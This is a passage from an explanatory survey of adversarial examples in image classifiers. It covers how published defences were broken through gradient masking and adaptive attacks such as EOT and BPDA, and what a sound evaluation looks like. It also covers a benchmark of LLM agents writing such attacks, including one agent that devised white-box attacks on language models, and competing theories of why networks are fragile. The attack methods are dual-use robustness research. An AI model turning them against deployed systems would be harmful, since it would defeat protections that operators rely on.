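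Rounding is one cause of shattered gradients. If the model alters each input at random, a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker can then average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Gradients can also become extremely small or large if a defence feeds its output back into itself many times. The attacker can sometimes avoid this by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables with more stable gradients.

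In defensive distillation, a prominent early case, the developer trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities. During training only, both networks divide their raw scores by a large constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. With two classes and a temperature of 40, the second network needs raw scores 200 apart to give the correct class a probability of 99.3%. Once the division is removed, the other class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small for the usual 32-bit number format. The computer stores it as zero, and the gradient of the loss becomes zero too.

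None of this changes which class has the highest score, so the adversarial examples remain. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with the attack described in the previous section, which compares raw scores and so avoids the conversion to probabilities. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review and testing tool, credits their result with establishing the pattern of an arms race between attacks and defences. Biggio and Roli note that attacks built on a substitute model with a smoother decision function also defeated distillation.

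Gradient masking is a serious objection to Mądry and colleagues' proposal to consider only opponents who use gradients of the loss. The rounded classifier resists such an opponent perfectly, but loses this protection if the opponent ignores the rounding.

### Adaptive attacks and the record of broken defences

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may adapt again. Published defences have a poor record against such attacks. For example, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites Carlini and Wagner, who evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples.

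Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The team broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, with an attack that succeeded against it 45% of the time.

One of the six defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack over the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to average over samples from that range, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Together with adversarial training, it appeared to reach 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a BPDA attack reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone scored 47%,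 so the encoding had made the model less robust. The designers had trained against a weak attack, and the model did not learn to resist a strong one. Both defences that held up consisted of training on adversarial examples.

Designers responded by testing their own defences more thoroughly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any defences had faced an adaptive attack in 2017 and about a third had in 2018, but by 2020 nearly all had. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

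The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs it keeps and make the loss jump. With adversarial training, its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.0% for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image at every step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

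Another of the thirteen defences tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking how much the scores changed. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. It could detect PGD images because the model was abnormally confident about them, and images from minimum-distortion attacks because they were so close to the decision boundary that noise changed the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the image the same raw scores as an ordinary picture from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the classifier misclassified every image and the detector flagged none of them.

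These counts don't show how often defences fail in general, because the 2018 review covered one conference and Tramèr and colleagues picked defences for their 2020 study that illustrated different ideas. But they reported every defence they had initially selected, so breaking all thirteen is strong evidence that the usual tests of the time were inadequate, even when designers tried to attack their own defences.

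### A defence from 2024

Ensemble Everything Everywhere was a more promising defence than most. It stacks copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and predicts the class from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer or class dominates. The defence achieved high accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Large perturbations aimed at a class such as "cat" also produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

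Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the designers' code and attacked 100 test images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. From the fourth row on, each attack builds on the one above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
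|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Build the images on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Average the gradient over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Tune the steps, the averaging and the loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

On both collections, removing CrossMax, the voting rule, lowered accuracy more than averaging over the noise did. The team replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked the simplified model, and tested the resulting images on the real one. This worked because CrossMax had been masking the gradient. All the methods were already known, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now mostly requires applying known techniques rigorously. They also reject the argument from cat-like features, because interpretable gradients are often found in robust models but don't prove that a model is robust.

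Attacks can also contain bugs. In the first version of the report, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so after k stages a perturbation could be as large as k times 8/255. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. The corrected attack still broke the defence, and the attackers now save their altered images and test them with a separate program.

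### Signs of a misleading test

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should be impossible if an attack is working properly. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found some of them in the published evaluation of SABRE, a defence that cleans each input before classifying it. The first attacks on one network in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of voting and adversarial machine learning, also did not work properly because of gradient masking.

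| What a sound test should show | A case where it did not |
|---|---|
| Many steps cause at least as many errors as one | SABRE scored higher under 100-step PGD than under FGSM |
| White-box attacks do at least as well as black-box ones | Thermometer encoding: 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, 67% against transferred images |
| An unlimited budget leaves no robust accuracy | *Busting the Paper Ballot*: 16% left with a budget of 255/255 |
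| Random search does no better than following gradients | A classifier reviewed by Tramèr and colleagues: a few thousand random attempts cut MNIST accuracy below 50%, after standard attacks had failed |
| Attacks do not make the model more accurate | SABRE on speech commands: 83.6% without an attack, 95.7% under PGD |

SABRE also appeared to keep about 93% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where an attacker can make every image the same grey. Carlini traced the impossible figures to one line of the testing code, which applied BPDA to the cleaning step and so replaced a useful gradient with a poor one. With that line removed and enough attack steps, accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

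The designers changed the code three more times, and each time Carlini reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 4% or less by altering a single line. One version rounded the inputs to a few levels, so its gradient was zero, as in the two-pixel example. In the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps.

A test can pass all these checks and still be too weak. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the published results for the noise-based detector, partly because its designers had reported so few figures. A more direct check is to run the attack on a problem with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues did this with a method that retrains only the last layer of the defended model so that every test image is sure to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed only 60% of these tests, so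 its failure to fool the real model was weak evidence that the model was robust.

Testers can also watch how an attack proceeds instead of looking only at the final score. Durgule recorded the loss, the gradient direction and the moment of failure at each PGD step, for 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The two PGD-trained models had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a model is.

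That comparison mixes two attack budgets. The loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar curves are expected. The accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% come from attacks with ε = 0.2. The experiment shows that a loss curve at one budget is a poor predictor of accuracy at a larger one, which is a good reason to measure the whole security evaluation curve.

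Durgule measured how closely the gradients at successive steps of the attack aligned, using a score that is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Early in the attack, the score averaged 0.76 for the model trained with ε = 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained with ε = 0.2. Stable gradients are therefore not necessary for high measured robustness. But unstable gradients make PGD less reliable, so the 68.24% might fall further under an attack that does not use gradients. Durgule did not run such an attack, and the study covers only one small network and one set of images.

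### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If each designer chooses their own attack, robustness figures from different papers are hard to compare. AutoAttack addresses this with a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size and each use a different loss. The third, FAB, also follows gradients but looks for a small perturbation. The fourth, Square, is a black-box attack that changes square patches at random and observes the model's scores.

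RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It has four tracks, each of which fixes the images, the norm and the budget. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took 186 adversarially trained models from these tracks.

| Images | Norm | Budget | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 |
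| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 |

The leaderboard lists each model's clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, network design, place and year of publication, and whether training used extra data. Bunzel complains that such figures make it hard to tell how much clean accuracy a model has lost, because they do not include the accuracy of a comparable model with ordinary training.

A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a defence it was not designed for, so it can greatly overstate the defence's robustness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an existing classifier and trained only the new network, very slowly and for at most one pass through the data. The combined model had no rounding or other obvious obstacle to gradients. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered its accuracy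 by only a few percentage points, but a variant of BPDA fooled it almost every time.

The Square attack does not use gradients, so it was partly effective against these models. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three of them and picked one at random to answer each query, which made Square less effective too. One such combination, built on adversarially trained classifiers, had an accuracy of 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

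RobustBench does not accept randomised models, so models that use this trick are excluded from its leaderboard. Developers can still run AutoAttack on such models, but the software displays an easily missed warning and suggests a version for randomised defences. Boytsov and colleagues point out that this version contains only gradient attacks, so it is weak against the kind of model they built.

Carlini criticises SABRE's designers for treating AutoAttack as an adaptive attack. AutoAttack's developers describe it as complementary to adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of the defences they studied.

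A RobustBench score also covers only one norm and one budget. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and found that their accuracy against the worst of these was below random guessing. The leaderboard is most useful for comparing adversarially trained models under the same threat model, because adversarial training does not usually depend on masked gradients. A new type of defence that scores well against AutoAttack still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

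### Can language models design the attacks?

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert time, which few designers can spare for other people's defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on large language models could do the work. The benchmark contains 24 defences that experts rewrote as clear teaching exercises and 51 implementations from real research code. An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy, so a defence that fails the test is not necessarily worthless.

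The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 4 broke 30%.

In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps to show where the agents failed. The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a useful FGSM attack on 13 and broke 11 with an iterative attack. Of its 40 failures, 29 therefore came before it had a gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions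 that did not exist in that version. The low success rate on real defences therefore reflects the agents' trouble with untidy code more than the strength of the defences.

These figures are for agents from 2025, and later agents are much stronger. By March 2026, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had used an agent to invent white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models.

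## Why do trained models have adversarial examples?

Attackers can find adversarial examples close to almost any image, in almost any ordinarily trained network. Small changes across an image can add up to a large change in the output when a network is sensitive to all of them, but this does not explain why networks become so sensitive. Proposed causes include the data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the design of networks, and the way training selects one solution among many. Several may act at once, so the most informative experiments remove one cause and check whether the adversarial examples disappear.

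### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Suppose a certain pixel is always 0.51 in pictures of cats and 0.49 in pictures of dogs, while the shape of the ears gives the right answer 95% of the time. Training that rewards only accuracy will favour the pixel. An attacker who can change pixels by 0.02 can then make the network label every cat a dog, and nobody looking at the picture will see the change. The network has still learned a real pattern, because the pixel does separate pictures of the two animals.

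Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such patterns are widespread in ordinary image collections. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an opponent has altered every image:

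E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

On this scale the pixel gives +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. With cats labelled +1 and dogs −1, the average of the label times this value is 1, so the pixel is useful. It is not robust, because a change of 0.02 reverses the sign for every image and lowers the average to −1.

To test whether real networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else could help:

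1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Assign each training image a new class, unrelated to what it shows.
3. Perturb the image slightly (by a Euclidean length of 0.5 for CIFAR-10) so that the network gives it the new class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the new class, and train a second network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test the second network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

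To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of cats labelled "deer". If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the second should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table shows the second network's accuracy in percent on unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
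| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

In the last row, where every cat is labelled "deer", the visible content of the training images consistently points to the wrong answer, so a network that learned what cats look like would label cats as deer in the test. The second network's accuracy of 43.7% means that it often relied on the faint perturbations instead.

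In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make a substitute for each training image. They took an unrelated picture and changed it until the network's last internal layer responded to it as it had to the original. The substitutes kept the information that the adversarially trained network used and little else. Ordinary training on them produced a network that was accurate on normal test images and also fairly robust. When the substitutes were made with an ordinarily trained network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Changing only the training data was therefore enough to change how vulnerable a network became.

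### The replies of 2019

The paper drew several published replies, and two of them limit what it proved. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations might contain traces of robust features, such as a deer's colouring. Goh took ten linear features from a robust model and trained a classifier on them alone, using the set with randomly chosen classes. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, so some robust information had leaked in. Goh compares this with an accuracy of 88%, but that figure appears to be for the reduced ImageNet. The leak looks considerably larger against the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%, and a linear model detects only part of it.

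The same test on the set with fixed classes gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, because robust features were misleading there by design. The main evidence for fragile features is therefore the 43.7%, not the more impressive figures from random classes.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The attack pushes an image towards a chosen class for one network while keeping ten other networks of the same design on the correct answer. It therefore cannot use what the networks have in common and has to rely on the peculiarities of a single network. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, using a rule that moved every class to the next one on the list. The table gives the results in percent. "Follows the picture" is the share of test images for which the second network gave the shifted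 label, such as "deer" for a cat.

| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | Second network: correct | Second network: follows the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

An ordinary network thus has many adversarial examples that are simply faults. The PGD rows also qualify the original result by showing that fragile features do not always outweigh the visible content. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the second network's predictions matched the visible content more often than the perturbation.

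In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's finding and said that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They claimed that repairing faults would not be enough, because an accurate network would still rely on fragile patterns. This claim is weaker than the one many readers took from the original paper's title, but the replies do not refute it.

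Engstrom and colleagues also answered Eric Wallace, who had shown that a network can learn a good deal from another network's wrong labels, even without perturbations. His results suggest that the network trained on those labels copies what the other has learned. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own hypothesis, since copying would help on real test images only if the copied patterns held there. The reply is sound, but it establishes only that perturbations contain information about the classes. A network might represent that information in a form quite unlike a separate fragile feature.

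### Why the examples transfer

Shared features could explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Two networks trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-class images made for a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

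Nakkiran's images, by contrast, neither transfer nor teach a new network anything about the true classes. Images could have had one property without the other, but in these experiments they had both or neither. This is good evidence that transfer depends on something general in the data. It also fits the poor transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, if the two designs pick up different patterns, although that explanation is easy to give after the fact.

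### Boundaries that lean towards the data

Tanay and Griffin disputed the argument from linearity and offered a geometric explanation. Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the decision boundary extends far beyond that part. A boundary can separate the images perfectly and still pass very close to them.

Suppose cats have x₁ = 1 and dogs have x₁ = −1, and a second feature x₂ stays within about 0.001 of zero for both. The rule "cat if x₁ > 0" leaves every image about 1 unit from the boundary. The rule "cat if x₁ + 100x₂ > 0" is just as accurate, because 100x₂ stays within about 0.1 of zero, but an attacker can change its answer by shifting x₂ by only about 0.01. Random noise of that length, spread over thousands of pixels, would barely change x₂, so testing on noisy images would not reveal the problem.

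The second rule's boundary tilts along a direction in which the data barely vary. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees reclassifies only 0.2% of the points, but it cuts a typical point's distance from the boundary to about a sixth.

Tanay and Griffin give two reasons why training might tilt a boundary. The tilt may improve accuracy, because a direction of low variance can contain real information about the class. Or it may only help to fit stray training examples. For linear support vector machines, the strength of regularisation controlled the angle of the tilt. Strong regularisation gave a boundary halfway between the average images of the two classes, while weak regularisation gave large tilts and overfitted the data. They therefore predict that proper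 regularisation removes the strongest adversarial examples.

This evidence comes from linear classifiers, however, and deep networks remain easy to fool under the regularisation that developers normally use. Tilting can still describe both sides of the 2019 dispute. A tilt that improves accuracy is a geometric description of a fragile feature. Other tilts only fit stray examples, and these are faults of the kind Nakkiran exploited.

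### Does high dimension make nearby errors unavoidable?

Some theorists have tried to show that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples. Their arguments start from concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces in which almost all the volume lies near any boundary that divides the space in half. Suppose images of 3,072 pixel values, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, are divided into "bright" and "dark" according to whether their average exceeds 0.5. Two random images are typically about 22.6 apart in Euclidean distance, but the distance from a random image to the boundary between bright and dark has a standard deviation of only 0.29, which corresponds to a change of about 0.005 per pixel. No other way of dividing the space in half puts typical images much farther from the boundary.

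*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) formalizes this property in theorems for data on a sphere and in a cube. In the cube, if a class takes up less than half the volume and the data are not too concentrated, most images in that class have an adversarial example nearby. The results are weaker for ℓ∞ perturbations, which most attacks on images use, than for ℓ2 ones. According to the paper, the existence of adversarial examples in the cube is inherently harder to prove under the ℓ∞ norm.

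These theorems use the prediction-change definition, so even a perfect classifier of bright and dark images would have "adversarial examples". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish them from a second group of theorems, which use the error-region definition and so apply only to classifiers that make some mistakes. If the data are spread through the space in the right way, even a small region of mistakes lies close to most inputs, and the change per pixel needed to reach it shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows.

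Whether these results apply to photographs depends on how photographs are distributed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the limit on each class's volume as the only condition of the cube theorem, but the original theorem also excludes data that are too concentrated, as natural images probably are. Almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static, so photographs occupy a tiny share of the cube. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, estimates that the images of a CIFAR-10 class have 10 to 20 dimensions out of 3,072, depending on the method. For ImageNet classes, the estimate is about 20 out of 150,528.

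*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in sets of small volume. This is because slightly shrinking a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of it. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.99 has about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of a ball of radius 1. A class can therefore be safe from changes of length 0.01 only if its images lie in a tiny core of the region that the classifier assigns to it. Photographs seem to be concentrated enough, so this result does not show that image classifiers must have adversarial examples.

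Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the high dimension of the regions that networks learn for each class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave some class a probability above 90%, then measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. They argue that if the region for "cat" spreads through nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog must be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, but even the most robust, with about 71% robust accuracy, had class regions of far higher dimension than natural images.

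The correlation between dimension and robustness is real, but it results partly from how the dimension is measured. The search starts from random noise, which varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network needs only a slight change to the noise, so the images remain almost as varied as the noise. A robust network requires a larger change, which removes more of the variation. The estimated dimension therefore reflects how easy a network is to fool, as well as the shape of its regions. The evidence would be more persuasive if reducing the dimension directly made networks more robust.

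### Networks that are fragile before training

If the design of networks causes adversarial examples, untrained networks should have them too. Theorists have proved that networks with random weights do. The first proofs covered fully connected networks in which each layer is narrower than the last, and later work removed the restriction on width. Proofs for convolutional networks, which are more relevant to images, took longer.

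Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the class predicted by a two-class convolutional network with random weights. The step's Euclidean length is of order ‖x‖/√N, where x is the input and N is the number of values in it. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √N is about 388, so the change is about 0.26% of the image's Euclidean length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network. In general, no attack could succeed with a substantially smaller change, because a random linear classifier needs a change of the same order.

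The proof combines three facts about such networks: the output is probably no larger than some constant a, its gradient has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the input. An attacker who follows the gradient over that distance meets a slope of at least 2C/3 all the way, which moves the output by at least 4a/3. That is more than a, so the sign changes. The main difficulty was bounding how much a random convolution can stretch its input. A longer argument shows that one step is enough.

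The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers that do not widen much from one to the next, weights drawn from the usual normal distribution, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition excludes the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for the ReLU.

An untrained network can be attacked even though it has neither learned useful patterns nor overfitted, so neither is necessary for fragility. Trained networks may still be fragile for a different reason. A random network's answers aren't correct to begin with, and its outputs are close to zero because thousands of unrelated terms nearly cancel. Training changes the weights so that these terms stop cancelling on real images. The experiment with substitute images also shows that ordinary training can make a network fairly robust on suitable data. The theorem is therefore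 best read as showing that training starts with a fragile function, and nothing in the ordinary loss rewards making that function less fragile.

Cubuk and colleagues also found that adversarial error depends little on what a network has learned. They trained a network on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised them all. Shuffled labels contain no general patterns to learn, yet the error on the training images grew with the attack budget in almost the same way as in normal networks. Across thousands of network designs and several image collections, the error caused by FGSM or PGD at small budgets ε was roughly proportional to ε raised to a power between 0.9 and 1.3.

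Cubuk and colleagues again explain the power law by near-ties between the two highest class scores, but the pattern is less surprising than it sounds. If images lie at many different distances from the boundary, including very short ones, doubling a small perturbation budget will roughly double the number that can be pushed across it, whatever caused the boundary to be there. The memorising network is more informative than the power law, because it was fragile even though it had no useful features to rely on.

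### What gradient descent prefers

Many different parameter settings can fit the same training data. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others, even though no one specified that preference. In linear regression, this bias can lead to a solution that is less robust than another that fits the data just as well.

Suppose a linear model is trained on one example with y = 1 and 101 features, of which the first equals 1 and the other hundred equal 0.1. Gradient descent that starts from zero keeps the coefficients proportional to the features, because the gradient of the squared loss is always a multiple of the feature vector x. It stops at 0.5 for the first coefficient and 0.05 for each of the others, which fits the example exactly. A model that uses only the first feature, with a coefficient of 1, also fits it exactly. The sum of the absolute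 coefficients, which determines how far an ℓ∞ opponent can move the prediction, is 1 for this simpler model but 5.5 for the one gradient descent finds, because gradient descent spreads the model's reliance over many weak features.

The order reverses against an ℓ2 opponent, because the coefficients found by gradient descent have a Euclidean length of 0.71, compared with 1 for the single-feature model. No exact fit has a shorter length. Gradient descent is therefore biased towards solutions with a small Euclidean length, which can be fragile against opponents limited by a different norm, and not towards fragile solutions in general.

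Nakkiran gives an example with a deep network. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can classify every image by its colour, even after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for a single pass through the data was robust.

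Fitting the wrong labels makes any network somewhat fragile, because every test image lies within 0.2 per pixel of a mislabelled one, but this does not explain fragility at 0.01. A network could make errors only very close to the memorised images, and nearly all test images would then withstand changes of up to about 0.18. Training did not find such a solution. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the fragility disappears without label noise or overfitting, so the example supports cleaner labels and earlier stopping more than it explains adversarial examples in general. Ilyas and colleagues, however, describe a problem in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and at least one is also perfectly robust, yet training with any standard loss leads to a fragile one, while adversarial training finds the robust one.

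### Features that share the same neurons

Researchers have recently looked for the cause inside the network. A layer often has to represent more features than it has units, so it gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. The overlaps rarely matter when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together so that they interfere with each other.

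Suppose a network must report which of four quantities is largest and has two internal units to store them. It can store the first as (1, 0), the second as (0, 1), the third as (−1, 0) and the fourth as (0, −1). The score for the first class is then the first quantity minus the third, and the score for the second class is the second quantity minus the fourth. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), these scores are 0.6 and 0.5, and the network correctly picks the first class. An attacker who can change each quantity by up to 0.04 changes the input to (0.56, 0.54, 0.04, 0). The first quantity is still the largest, but its score is now 0.52 and the second class's score is 0.54, so the network wrongly picks the second class. With four internal units, each quantity would have its own unit, and an attacker could change the prediction only by changing which quantity is largest.

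Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on a task of this kind. When the networks had as many units as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer units than classes, PGD found perturbations that pointed in nearly the same direction as those predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97).

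Their results on transfer suggest that correlations in the data affect how networks arrange features. When the input features were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features tended to occur together in pairs, 33% did. When a pattern of correlations linked all the classes, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and transfer rose to 98%. Like the account of Ilyas and colleagues, this one predicts transfer between models that learn from similar data, but it attributes that transfer to shared overlaps between features rather than to shared patterns that are fragile in themselves.

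The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last internal layer of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. With two units for ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the network's clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16, and attacks still succeeded. Something other than these overlaps must explain most of the wider network's vulnerability, which is consistent with the paper's description of superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause.

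They also report that stronger weight decay, a standard form of regularisation, reduced the number of dimensions in the internal representation and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They infer that regularisation may create vulnerability, whereas Tanay and Griffin expected it to reduce vulnerability. The correlation does not settle the disagreement, because it describes how attacks work and not how often they succeed.

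Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also examined versions of ResNet-18 trained against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately.

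That result could also plausibly mean that robustness reduces superposition. If adversarial training makes a network discard fragile features, fewer features remain to share the units, so superposition falls. Ilyas and colleagues would predict the same measurement. Altering superposition in a real network could distinguish the two explanations, but Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to do this.

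### What people can see in the perturbations

Fragile features are fragile by a human standard, because people decide which changes to an image should not matter. This makes it relevant whether a perturbation made for a machine means anything to a person. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, describes experiments in which people were asked to choose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they chose the computer's label at a rate well above chance.

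People can thus see some of what misleads machines, at least when they look for it. But they were asked to predict a machine's answer, so their choices do not show that the perturbations changed what they saw themselves. A person can recognise a cat and still notice a texture that might make a computer classify it as something else.

The essay accepts the argument of Ilyas and colleagues and suggests that people miss fragile features because their eyesight is not sharp enough or because the patterns are fine-grained and spread over the whole image. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer gave some support for this in their reply to the 2019 paper, which showed that models can learn to classify pictures from only the finest detail. The two findings are compatible if perturbations mix faint visible cues with patterns that people cannot see, as Goh's measurements of leakage also suggest.

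### Which findings separate the explanations

Most of the disagreement concerns whether a single cause is enough, and a few experiments rule that out.

| Finding | Counts against |
|---|---|
| A network learns the true classes from perturbed images with misleading labels | Overfitting or random weights as the only cause |
| Ordinary training on filtered images gives a fairly robust network | Network design or input dimension as the only cause |
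| Some adversarial examples neither transfer nor teach a new network anything | Useful features as the only cause |
| A network that memorises random labels is also fragile | Useful features as the only cause |
| Random convolutional networks are fragile before training | Training as the only cause |

Other results are compatible with nearly every account. Any classifier whose boundary passes close to the data will withstand random noise better than a deliberate attack, and its errors will increase roughly in proportion to the perturbation budget while that budget is small. Robust networks have lower-dimensional class regions and less superposition, but this does not identify a cause, because adversarial training could produce both by removing fragile features. Transfer between models favours explanations based on the data, but it could result from either shared features or shared overlaps.

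## Does training on worst-case inputs make a model robust?

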